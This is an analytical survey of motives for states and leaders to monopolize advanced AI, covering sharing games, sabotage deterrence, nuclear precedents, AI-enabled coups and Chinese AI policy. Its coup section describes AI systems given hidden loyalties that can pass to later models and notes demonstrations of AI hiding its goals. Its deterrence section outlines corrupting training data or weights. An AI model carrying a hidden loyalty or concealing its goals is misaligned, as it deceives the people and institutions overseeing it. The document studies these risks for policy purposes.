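*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states compete to protect themselves in a world with no central authority, not because they want to dominate. A simple game shows how far this motive could explain a state's refusal to share AI.

Two states each choose whether to share their best AI with the other or keep it to themselves. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff, and the second is state B's.

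| | B shares | B excludes |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A excludes** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Neither state wants to dominate, since each prefers mutual sharing, worth 4, to being ahead, worth 3. What each fears is sharing alone and getting 1. Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will share. A's expected payoffs are:

- Sharing: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p
- Excluding: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

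Sharing is at least as good as excluding only if p is at least one half. Two peaceful states that each put p at 40% will both exclude, and each will get 2 instead of 4.

If the payoff for excluding a state that shares rises from 3 to 5, excluding is worth 2 + 3p, which is always one more than sharing. A state then excludes its rival however much it trusts that rival to share. This becomes true once the payoff passes 4, the value of mutual sharing.

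Fear can produce nearly the same result without any ambition. If the excluder's payoff is again 3, but a state that shares alone risks conquest and its payoff falls from 1 to −7, it will share only if it is at least 90% sure that its rival will too. Under the dominance argument, both payoffs change, because superior AI would be a greater prize for an ambitious state and a greater danger to everyone else. An outsider who sees only that a state is keeping its AI from a rival therefore cannot tell whether ambition or fear matters more to it.

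A change in the level of danger would reveal more about a state's motives. If reliable inspections raised each side's confidence to 95%, a state that withheld AI out of fear would begin to share it, while one that withheld it out of ambition would not. In practice, confidence may be falling. The Cairo Review argues that American companies' warnings about the military dangers of AI strengthen the case for denying it to China, which deepens Chinese suspicion of those companies.

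The game also leaves out the danger of the race itself. Suppose excluding a sharer is worth 5, but mutual exclusion is worth 0 because two states racing each other are likely to fight or lose control of their AI. A state that expects its rival to exclude it would then do better to share and get 1. Leaders might not see it that way. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and worry that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, that without very strong evidence of danger it would be rational for both sides to keep going.

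Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman take the opposite view in their paper *The Manhattan Trap*. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they used game theory to argue that a race to superintelligence would threaten stability even more than the nuclear race did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

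Repeating the game makes sharing easier. A state that gets 5 today by refusing to share may get only 2 in every later round, because its rival will stop sharing. Even an ambitious state would then share if it valued the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But the dominance argument implies that there may be no next round, because a state that has fallen far enough behind cannot retaliate. In that case, some other penalty would have to deter a state from refusing to share in the first place.

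### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. Under MAIM, if one state made a bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They would have reason to do so whether or not they expected that state to keep control of its AI, since they could end up at the mercy of either a dominant state or an uncontrolled AI.

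The attacks would escalate in stages, starting with spies finding out what the rival was building. Insiders or hackers might then secretly corrupt the training data or weights so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, the attackers could openly disable a data centre's cooling or power supply, and after that they could bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and the project's total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

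In the game with the larger prize, suppose sabotage stops half of all bids for monopoly, and each stopped bid leaves both states with 2. The expected payoff from excluding a state that shares falls from 5 to 3.5, and the expected payoff from sharing with a state that excludes rises from 1 to 1.5. Sharing is then worthwhile again when p is at least one half. If sabotage succeeds less than a third of the time, excluding remains the better choice whatever the rival does.

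Hendrycks and colleagues believe this kind of deterrence already exists, but that governments need to maintain it. They recommend agreeing in advance on what would provoke each kind of attack, placing large data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. They expect a stalemate that delays superintelligence and leaves nobody able to distribute it. Their plan would also keep advanced chips from terrorists and small hostile states, so the major powers would retain an advantage over some other countries.

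One objection is that rivals may not know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a government could miss the signs of a real breakthrough, or mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance and attack without cause. Inspections would help, but a state that feared sabotage might not want to show rivals where its most important computers are.

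Sabotage could also start the war it is meant to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for deterrence over a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. But it warns that if companies made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Better security is the usual way to prevent theft of a model's weights, but it would also make this form of deterrence depend more on the threat of missile attack.

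The threat of sabotage might also not be credible, and the damage might not last. Hendrycks and colleagues note that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Even a successful attack on a data centre might only delay a project if its owners had kept copies of the model weights elsewhere. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reach a sceptical conclusion in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025).

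Researchers at RAND have suggested ways to make a rival's lead less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage is itself dangerous, because it drives states into an all-out race. They want the United States to become resilient enough to withstand an AI-driven attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Both proposals would make falling behind less harmful, which would reassure a state that acts from fear but do less to stop one that wants dominance for its own sake.

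### What states did with the atomic bomb

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The monopoly did not give it dominance over the Soviet Union, which tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. However, the early American stockpile was small, and Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that superintelligence is both a weapon and a way to speed up all later weapons research.

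Allison and Schmidt describe how President Truman asked Henry Stimson, his secretary of war, to consider sharing the American nuclear monopoly with the Soviet Union, because he feared an arms race. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines onwards. No country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and controls afterwards, and the plan failed.

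This resembles the game with the smaller prize. The American and Soviet governments both said they wanted a world without national nuclear arsenals, but each wanted the other to take the first risk. Both may also have been insincere. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, and the American plan would have left the United States as the only country that knew how to build one.

Less than two months after Baruch's speech, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which placed nuclear materials under a government commission and stopped the exchange of weapons information with other countries. The ban applied even to Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. President Roosevelt had secretly promised Britain's prime minister in 1944 that cooperation would continue after the war. Few members of Congress knew about the promise, but they did know that Soviet spies had penetrated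 the wartime project, partly through a British physicist.

Britain was a close ally and had not quarrelled with Washington, so the reward-and-punish motive explains its exclusion poorly. A security motive explains it better, and also fits the later change of policy. In 1958, after Britain had built its own atomic and hydrogen bombs, Congress allowed the United States to share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress, which in practice meant Britain. By then, withholding the designs could no longer keep Britain from becoming a nuclear power.

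Soviet aid to China fits the claim about communist states more closely. In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb and technical data. Nikita Khrushchev had survived an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him that June and wanted Mao Zedong's backing. The two leaders then quarrelled over a proposed joint submarine fleet and over China's shelling of islands held by Taiwan. In June 1959 the Soviet Union told China it would not deliver the bomb, and it withdrew its advisers the following year.

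The timing fits the reward-and-punish motive, which predicts that access begins when a leader needs support and ends after a quarrel. But Mao had also alarmed Soviet leaders by talking calmly about how many people would survive a nuclear war, and Moscow was negotiating with the West over a ban on nuclear tests. A cautious government might have withheld the bomb for those reasons alone.

Like communist states, the United States used nuclear technology to win cooperation. Its Atoms for Peace programme, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology if they promised not to use it for weapons. Amodei compares his entente strategy to this programme, and Aschenbrenner recommends a similar exchange for AI.

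### Where the comparison with AI fails

Allison and Schmidt point out that governments, not private companies, led the development of nuclear weapons. The state therefore already owned the technology when Congress restricted it in 1946. A government that wanted the same control of AI would have to take that control from companies with customers around the world.

AI is also easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. British scientists came home from the Manhattan Project knowing much of what was needed to make a bomb, but Britain still took years to build the reactors and factories. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough suitable computers to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore compare AI chips to uranium, since both are physical goods that a state can track and withhold.

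Cheating on an AI agreement is harder to detect than cheating on a nuclear one, and it might matter more. The United States learned of the first Soviet nuclear test within weeks from radioactive particles in the air, but an advance in AI methods need not leave such a trace. Aschenbrenner adds that arms control worked in the 1980s partly because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones would not have changed the balance. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a small secret project could upset any agreement.

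Nuclear deterrence also gives states a reason to wait that an AI race may lack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large a prize would have to be before a nuclear first strike became worthwhile:

V = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the other side's weapons, D is the damage if it fails, and I is the cost of making the attempt. If π is 0.5 and I is 10, raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises the prize needed to justify a strike from 120 to 1,020. A state therefore has less reason to strike when failure would do more damage. In the paper's model of an AGI race, D has no such effect, because waiting does not make a state safer from a disaster caused by its rival. This result assumes that waiting does not persuade the rival to slow down, and that the rival faces no threat of sabotage.

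As a means of rewarding and punishing other states, AI differs from nuclear weapons mainly in that a state can let others use it without giving it to them. The United States kept custody of the nuclear warheads it stationed in allied countries, but those countries could not use them for civilian work. A government that controlled the best AI could let foreign customers use it to run hospitals or design products, and still be able to cut them off. It would have less reason than the nuclear powers had to refuse access altogether, and more opportunity to attach political conditions.

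## How researchers analyse AI and extreme concentration of power

If a government took control of the best AI, whether to keep it from rivals or to bargain with it abroad, a few people inside that government could then take it for themselves. Researchers call the general danger power concentration, meaning that a small group gains control over decisions that many people or institutions used to share. They have mostly studied what leaders could do with exclusive control of AI, and much less whether leaders want it. They do suggest some reasons why leaders might, several of which have little to do with rewarding allies.

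### Replacing the people who could refuse

The most detailed account is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Like the winning coalition model, it starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers. In that model, the ruler has to pay these helpers, but *AI-Enabled Coups* focuses more on their ability to refuse. It defines the danger as a seizure of power in which AI does what once required human accomplices.

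In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups work without AI. Most soldiers do not want to fight their comrades, so in a crisis they try to join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and government buildings, announce that the generals support them, and rely on the lack of visible resistance to convince everyone else. A tenth of an army could succeed this way even if most of the rest preferred the old government, because nobody dares to ask what the others think.

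More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any took place in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to obey the law. Even a successful plotter needs the rest of society to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because of widespread discontent.

Advanced AI could remove these protections, most simply if armies replace soldiers with robots that openly obey one person. Davidson thinks programming such robots to follow the president, who is commander-in-chief, might be legal under current American law. An army in a hurry might also train them to obey both the law and the president without deciding which takes priority. A president could ask for this without planning a coup, since obedient machines are also useful for ordinary purposes.

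Hidden loyalties are harder to notice, because an AI system with one would appear to serve the army or ministry that bought it while working for someone else. The leaders of AI companies are best placed to arrange this because they control how the systems are made. One generation of AI could also pass the loyalty on to the next. In April 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty without colleagues noticing, but this safeguard might disappear if AI took over the research.

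The remaining danger is that a few people get sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design, political strategy or persuasion. They would shut out legislators, employees and fellow citizens as well as foreign states. Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them, and that delay would matter much more if AI progress sped up.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains why a small lead could grow even if everyone follows the same path. Suppose a leader is always one year ahead of a follower. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always twice as capable. But if growth accelerates, the gap can widen. For example, capability might equal 1 divided by the number of years left before some future date. When the leader has ten years left, the follower has eleven, so the leader is only 10% more capable. When the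 leader has one year left, it is twice as capable, and with five weeks left, it is about eleven times as capable. No real technology could follow that curve to its end, so the size of the lead would depend on how long the acceleration lasted.

Davidson and his co-authors describe several routes to power, which suit different people:

| Route | Who is best placed to use it | What has to happen first |
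|---|---|---|
| Ordering openly loyal machines to act | A head of state or senior officer | The army replaces many soldiers with autonomous systems that put one person's orders above the law |
| Calling on hidden loyalties | Most likely a company leader | The army buys systems whose true loyalty its testers have missed |
| Hacking the army's machines | An official or company leader with the best cyber tools | The army depends on autonomous weapons, many of them with the same flaws |
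| Building a secret force | A company leader, head of state or senior officer | AI and robots can design and make weapons without human workers |
| Removing checks on power from within | A head of state | The leader gets better AI than the opposition, or replaces officials with loyal AI |

The last route has the most support from recent history. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian governments might lose control of AI-dependent forces, notes that democracies now decay more often through leaders gradually expanding their own powers than through classic coups. Davidson's examples are Venezuela and Hungary. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce tax or licensing rules strictly against opponents while ignoring the same offences by friends.

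Favouritism carried out by AI is different from using access to AI as a reward. The motive to control AI in order to reward and punish people may weaken as AI improves. Forethought warns that after a coup, the new ruler could replace even the closest allies with machines. A ruler who managed this would have exclusive control of AI and no need to share its benefits. Granting access as a favour makes most sense earlier, when AI is valuable but the ruler still depends on people.

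### Safeguards and their weak points

Forethought recommends rules requiring AI to follow the law, refuse to help create hidden loyalties, and not serve the private interests of any party or politician. It also recommends that no single person command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Independent auditors would examine each model and its training data, separate teams would control different stages of development, and companies would store a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that others could detect tampering. These measures would have to apply to the chief executive as well as junior staff.

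Access to each AI capability would depend on how dangerous it is. AI that gives strategic advice should usually be available to everyone, including the opposition. Hacking tools should go first to people who defend critical systems, and weapons research should stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing it. Unlike the selective access a ruler would want, this gives powerful tools to people who could stop the ruler.

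Another recommendation is to buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one company with a hidden agenda cannot subvert the whole army. How well this works depends on whether the other suppliers' machines would resist a coup. Suppose each of three suppliers independently has a 5% chance of being compromised. If a coup needs two of them, the chance that one is possible is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for an army with a single supplier. But Davidson told AXRP that 10% of the machines might be enough if the other 90% did nothing. If one compromised supplier is enough, the chance with three suppliers rises to about 14%.

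The loyal machines, or the remaining human soldiers, therefore have to be willing to step in to stop a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* similarly argues that dividing control of computing helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. But a machine that intervenes in a constitutional crisis has to judge which side is acting legally. Forethought considers letting a committee interpret the rules, but points out that the committee could stage a coup itself if all military AI obeyed it.

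A determined leader could also abolish many of these safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors reply that some, such as the terms of a contract with a supplier, can't be changed without the other side's agreement. They also expect many would-be coup leaders to be opportunists who would never try unless an opportunity arose. This argument seems stronger for company executives than for heads of state, some of whom have spent years dismantling courts and legislatures that constrained them.

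### Concentration that nobody plans

Most people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they need human work to function. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending about 70%, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. If AI did most of the work, people would lose income, and with it much of their influence over what the economy produces.

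Governments would give tasks to AI because it would be cheaper than human staff, because rival states would be doing the same, and because AI officials, if they stayed under control, would not take bribes or build their own followings. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. A government that tried to protect workers would face lobbying from companies that had grown rich by replacing them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

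On this account, a government could acquire enormous power over its citizens without seeking it, so the growth of state power over AI would be little evidence of anyone's motives. Kulveit and colleagues think the government might also lose much of that power to the AI systems themselves, leaving officials formally in charge of decisions they no longer understood.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. Because societies argue about major changes and organize against them, he finds it implausible that people would drift into catastrophe without serious opposition. *Gradual Disempowerment* partly anticipates this objection by arguing that competitors would displace anyone who held out. That answer is good for a single company in a competitive market but less convincing for a large state. A state can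 impose the same limits on all its companies at once, although it would still have to worry about foreign rivals.

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes a combination of deliberate and unplanned causes. In the worst outcome it considers, a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. Seizing one government would not be enough to bring this about, since no country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income. But a country or company with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI might grow faster than everyone else until it owned nearly everything. People might also fail to notice or resist the concentration of power if they relied on AI advisers that favoured the companies that made them.

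In the profile's fictional scenario, the American government merges all AI development under a secret council because it fears China. One company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. The state keeps formal control of AI, but the company gradually gains real control without its executives having to seize power, because its systems draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options.

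Rose Hadshar wrote the profile and co-wrote the coup report, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. But her emphasis differs between them. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she stressed gradual changes more than deliberate seizures of power.

### Whether a dictatorship could become permanent

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about permanent dictatorship in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). He distinguishes totalitarian governments, which aim to remake human behaviour, from ordinary dictatorships. Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and Caplan argues that they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to keep power.

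These regimes did not last long. In extracts from the chapter on Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. He asks whether this was inevitable or lucky. The regimes' main weakness was succession, because the next leader might not share the founder's beliefs. A regime could try to shield future leaders from outside ideas, but while freer countries existed, it had to learn from them to keep up, and what its officials saw there weakened their faith. Caplan concludes that the main dangers are any technology that solves the succession problem and any movement towards world government.

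80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that AI systems do not die, so they could preserve an oppressive regime for millennia. But the regime's founder cannot foresee every situation, so a person or the AI would have to decide how the original goals applied to new ones. A person with that authority would in effect be the founder's successor. If the AI had it, the regime would last only as long as the AI's interpretation stayed close to the founder's.

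Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about half a percent per century. He called the question one of "complexity and guesswork", and wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. The estimate predates frontier AI, so it is a poor guide to how much AI adds to the risk.

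His reasoning does suggest a motive for exclusive control. A regime that wanted to last would benefit if its freer and richer neighbours disappeared, even if they posed no military threat, because its officials could no longer compare the two systems. It might want to monopolize advanced AI for that reason alone. This form of the regime-survival motive would give it no particular reason to share AI with its allies.

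### One state-led project or several

The argument for merging a country's AI efforts into one state-led project is that it would be safer. A single developer has no domestic competitor to beat, so it has less reason to cut corners. It can also concentrate money and guards in one place, which should make its model weights harder to steal. If three companies each had a 10% chance of losing their best model to foreign spies, there would be a 27% chance of at least one theft, compared with 10% for a single project with the same defences. 80,000 Hours adds that if only one actor had access to dangerous capabilities, terrorists would be less able to use AI to make biological weapons.

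Some supporters want the project to do more than protect itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the idea that the first state to reach superintelligence could use its advantage to stop all other AI programmes by force. But whoever controlled an AI that strong at the time could also use it to overthrow the government that paid for it, which the paper calls a "snap coup".

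Forethought gives three reasons why a single project makes coups more likely:

- Outsiders would know too little to check its models for hidden loyalties, and its own AI could not be trusted to do the checking.
- Without competitors it would have less commercial reason to share its best capabilities with anyone else.
- The army and the civil service would depend on one supplier, so a single hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect every system they used.

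Researchers disagree partly about which failure is worse. If there are several projects, a rival needs to steal from only one to get a powerful model, but it would still face other powerful actors. A single project is less likely to suffer a theft, but if insiders seized control, there might be nobody able to reverse it. Forethought therefore opposes centralization unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether concentrated power would make other AI dangers better or worse overall, partly because the struggle for that power could make competitors more reckless.

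If a government centralizes AI development anyway, Forethought prefers a partnership with companies to nationalization, with several organizations selling access to the resulting models. Legislators and courts would oversee the project, ideally together with allied countries. Forethought cites the Quebec Agreement, made between Britain and the United States during the Manhattan Project, as a model for sharing decisions internationally. The precedent is not very reassuring, since Congress cut Britain off from nuclear weapons information soon after the war.

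International control has a similar problem. Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could be used to justify a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. *Risks of stable totalitarianism* accepts that the world may need shared monitoring and enforcement to stop misuse of AI, and that totalitarian leaders could capture the institutions responsible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe, and that the result depends on whether people can challenge decisions and hold those in charge to account.

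A government could centralize AI solely for security reasons and still gain the means to reward and punish people. The project's founders would not choose its later leaders, who could use a list of approved users, drawn up to exclude spies, to shut out political opponents.

### Reasons to doubt the danger

Nobody has documented an AI-enabled coup, so the coup report relies on hypothetical scenarios, the history of ordinary coups and laboratory demonstrations that AI can hide its goals. This evidence shows that the steps in such a coup are conceivable, but not how likely the whole sequence is.

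Capabilities may also spread too quickly for anyone to monopolize them. 80,000 Hours accepts that AI might not undergo runaway improvement, that those behind the leader might catch up, and that competition might keep giving consumers better models. Opponents of a would-be dictator could then use their own AI to find legal weaknesses, expose propaganda and defend computers. Forethought agrees that wide access would make a takeover much harder, but argues that rising costs will probably reduce the number of companies that can compete, and that developers are likely to keep the most dangerous military tools from the public for a long time.

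Existing institutions would resist too, because voters, courts, journalists and rich people outside the AI industry all stand to lose. Would-be rulers might also distrust the technology, since AI that did not reliably obey could turn on them. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* reasoned that if someone seized a country with AI and the AI then handed over power as instructed, that would suggest the technical problem of making AI obedient had been solved.

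Warnings about power grabs could also help cause them. 80,000 Hours worries that people who believe everyone else is trying to seize power may try to seize it first. Jedlička illustrates the general mechanism with a bank that fails because its customers expect it to. The same could happen between a government and its AI companies if officials took control to prevent a coup by the companies, and executives resisted because they feared one by the government.

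### The argument over Mythos

Less than a year after the coup report came out, Anthropic announced Mythos, which it considered too dangerous for general release. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a 2026 forum post, reports that in testing the model found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one more than 25 years old in a system known for its security. The post argues that this makes some routes to a coup more plausible, mainly because a smaller group could now cause serious disruption at a decisive moment. *The coup that arrived early*, another post from the same debate, goes further, arguing that the report's warnings had begun to resemble the present.

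The second claim is too strong. Mythos is good evidence that one organization can hold hacking abilities far ahead of what the public has, which is one of the three dangers in the report. It is not evidence that anyone has built AI with hidden loyalties or that soldiers' obedience no longer matters. Seizing power by hacking requires an army that already depends on autonomous weapons. Someone who used Mythos to shut down a capital's electricity would cause chaos, but would still have to persuade human soldiers to accept a new government.

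Anthropic's response was close to what Forethought had recommended for hacking tools. Its restricted release of Mythos, called Project Glasswing, let organizations such as Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also let a private company decide who could defend themselves, although the company did not always make the final decision, since the US government later restricted a public version.

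A comment on *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* suggests that the countries most at risk are those with weak governments, poor civilian control of the army and digital systems that depend on a few critical points. The commenter could not name these countries but was certain that their governments had no relationship with the leading AI companies. If so, a list of trusted partners based on who runs the world's most important software would leave out the states where a small group with powerful hacking tools could most easily take over.

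## What governments say they want

China, Russia and the United States have all stated their ambitions for AI in strategy papers and leaders' speeches. Commentators on these texts often confuse three aims. A government may want to lead, by having the best models or the strongest industry, to control how people at home build and use AI, or to keep AI away from other countries. Only the last aim comes close to exclusive control, since a country can lead an industry without being its only supplier, as Japan did with cars in the 1980s.

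### China's plans and speeches

China's State Council, or cabinet, issued an AI development plan in July 2017, which DigiChina published in English as *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. State media published a summary, which the Georgetown University research centre CSET translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Three months later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). In March 2026 the legislature adopted the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities up to 2030. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* is an English version. That July, Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai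 (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026).

| Text | On leading | On control | On other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 development plan | "First-mover advantage"; China to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030 | AI should be "safe, reliable, and controllable" and help maintain social stability | Open-source sharing; Chinese contributions to AI worldwide |
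| Politburo session, 2025 | "Win superiority in the field of AI" | "Autonomously controllable" hardware and software | AI can be an "international public good" |
| Governance action plan, 2025 | No goal for China | Safety, controllability and respect for national sovereignty | Removal of technology barriers |
| Five-Year Plan, 2026 | "Strategic initiative in fierce international competition" | An "independent, controllable" computing ecosystem; registration of algorithms | A world AI organization; help for poorer countries |
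| Xi's speech, 2026 | No goal for China | AI "always under human control" | AI not to be "a solo performance by a single country" |

Goals for getting ahead in AI appear only in the three texts that direct Chinese officials, not in the two for foreign audiences. But China's leaders also tell their own officials to share. The Politburo summary and the Five-Year Plan both call for helping poorer countries to develop AI, which suggests that the talk of sharing is not just for show. Getting ahead and sharing are compatible aims, because a country that wants to lead an industry also wants foreign customers.

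The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, goes further in *China's AI Ambitions* (2025), interpreting the Politburo session as evidence that the Party wants to dominate the technologies of the future. But the passage it quotes from Xi only describes AI as a strategic technology behind a new industrial revolution. His remark about winning superiority is better evidence, though it is still about leading other countries in AI, not about being the only country that has it.

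Much of the leadership that Chinese planners describe is commercial. The 2017 plan set a target of more than 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry by 2030, and according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan by 2025. If the two figures cover the same businesses, China met the target five years early. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the latest plan also prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI and more uncrewed weapons.

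The official calls for openness leave room for exceptions. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks countries to allow the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", without defining "sensitive". China could therefore hold back its most dangerous or valuable AI and still claim to have kept its word. By July 2026 the media reported that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open models, and a Chinese export proposal followed in October.

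### What "controllable" means

Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German research institute MERICS, notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that "controllable" can refer to political control, to cybersecurity or to a preference for domestic technology. The context usually shows which. When Xi told the Politburo that China needed controllable chips and basic software, he meant supplies that foreigners could not cut off. China fears being cut off because it buys or copies much of its chip technology from abroad, and the United States restricts what it can buy.

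The word has a more political meaning when applied to chatbots. Geopolitical Monitor cites Chinese rules that require AI companies to promote "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion of state power. It concludes that the rules mainly serve to keep the Party in control. They fit the regime-survival motive because they apply to all users alike.

The Party also wants to use AI to watch the public. The State Council wrote in 2017 that AI could detect changes in group psychology in time for officials to react, and the Five-Year Plan extends AI to public security and internet management. After a Politburo session on online censorship in November 2025, CSET judged in its introduction to *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025) that Xi saw AI more as a way to help the Party control the internet than as a threat to that control. Such surveillance could help a government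 identify people to punish, but it would not show that the government meant to punish them by depriving them of AI.

In his Shanghai speech, Xi used "control" in a further sense when he called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Arcesati believes this was his first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. She is not sure he shares many Western researchers' worry about machines pursuing their own goals. But the phrase does refer to people's control over machines, and a democratic leader could have used it.

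### The world AI organization

China's main proposal for sharing AI is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

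Several founders are on poor terms with Washington, but Indonesia, Brazil and Kazakhstan deal with both Washington and Beijing. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) describes the body as open to all sovereign states. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that it is not part of the United Nations. Yet a year earlier, the foreign ministry had said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, still attended the signing and told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

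Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also announced AI cooperation centres with regional groups from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Arab world. Nothing in the speech limits these offers to WAICO members or to countries that vote with China. The offers are also cheap, since 5,000 places spread over the 130 or so countries that count as developing come to seven or eight a year each. *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) summarizes a separate, broader government plan from the same week, which includes measures to improve access to data and computing power and to promote open-source development.

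Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, argues in DigiChina's forum on the speech that this generosity is strategic. She sees cheap, open Chinese models as a rare chance to make other countries dependent on the Chinese "stack", meaning the chips, cloud services and software used with the models. WAICO would help by steering developing countries towards that stack. Their dependence would bring in revenue, and Beijing could later threaten to cut off supply. Open weights would weaken that threat, but a dependent country would still need a supplier of chips and newer models.

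China also gives up little by opposing monopoly while American companies have the best models. According to China Policy, Beijing describes American controls on chips and model weights as an attempt to preserve technological hegemony. Any country in second place would have reason to say this, regardless of what it planned to do if it took the lead.

### Whether China is racing for human-level AI

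American policy rests heavily on the belief that China is racing to build AGI, or human-level AI. Specialists on China disagree about whether it is, and both sides have found new support in the Five-Year Plan.

Those who see a race can point to China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The plan calls for studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which a developer would want for training frontier models. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" in AI and other advanced technologies. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI. Xi's warning about loss of control is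 also easier to explain if he expects very capable AI than if he regards it as a tool for factories.

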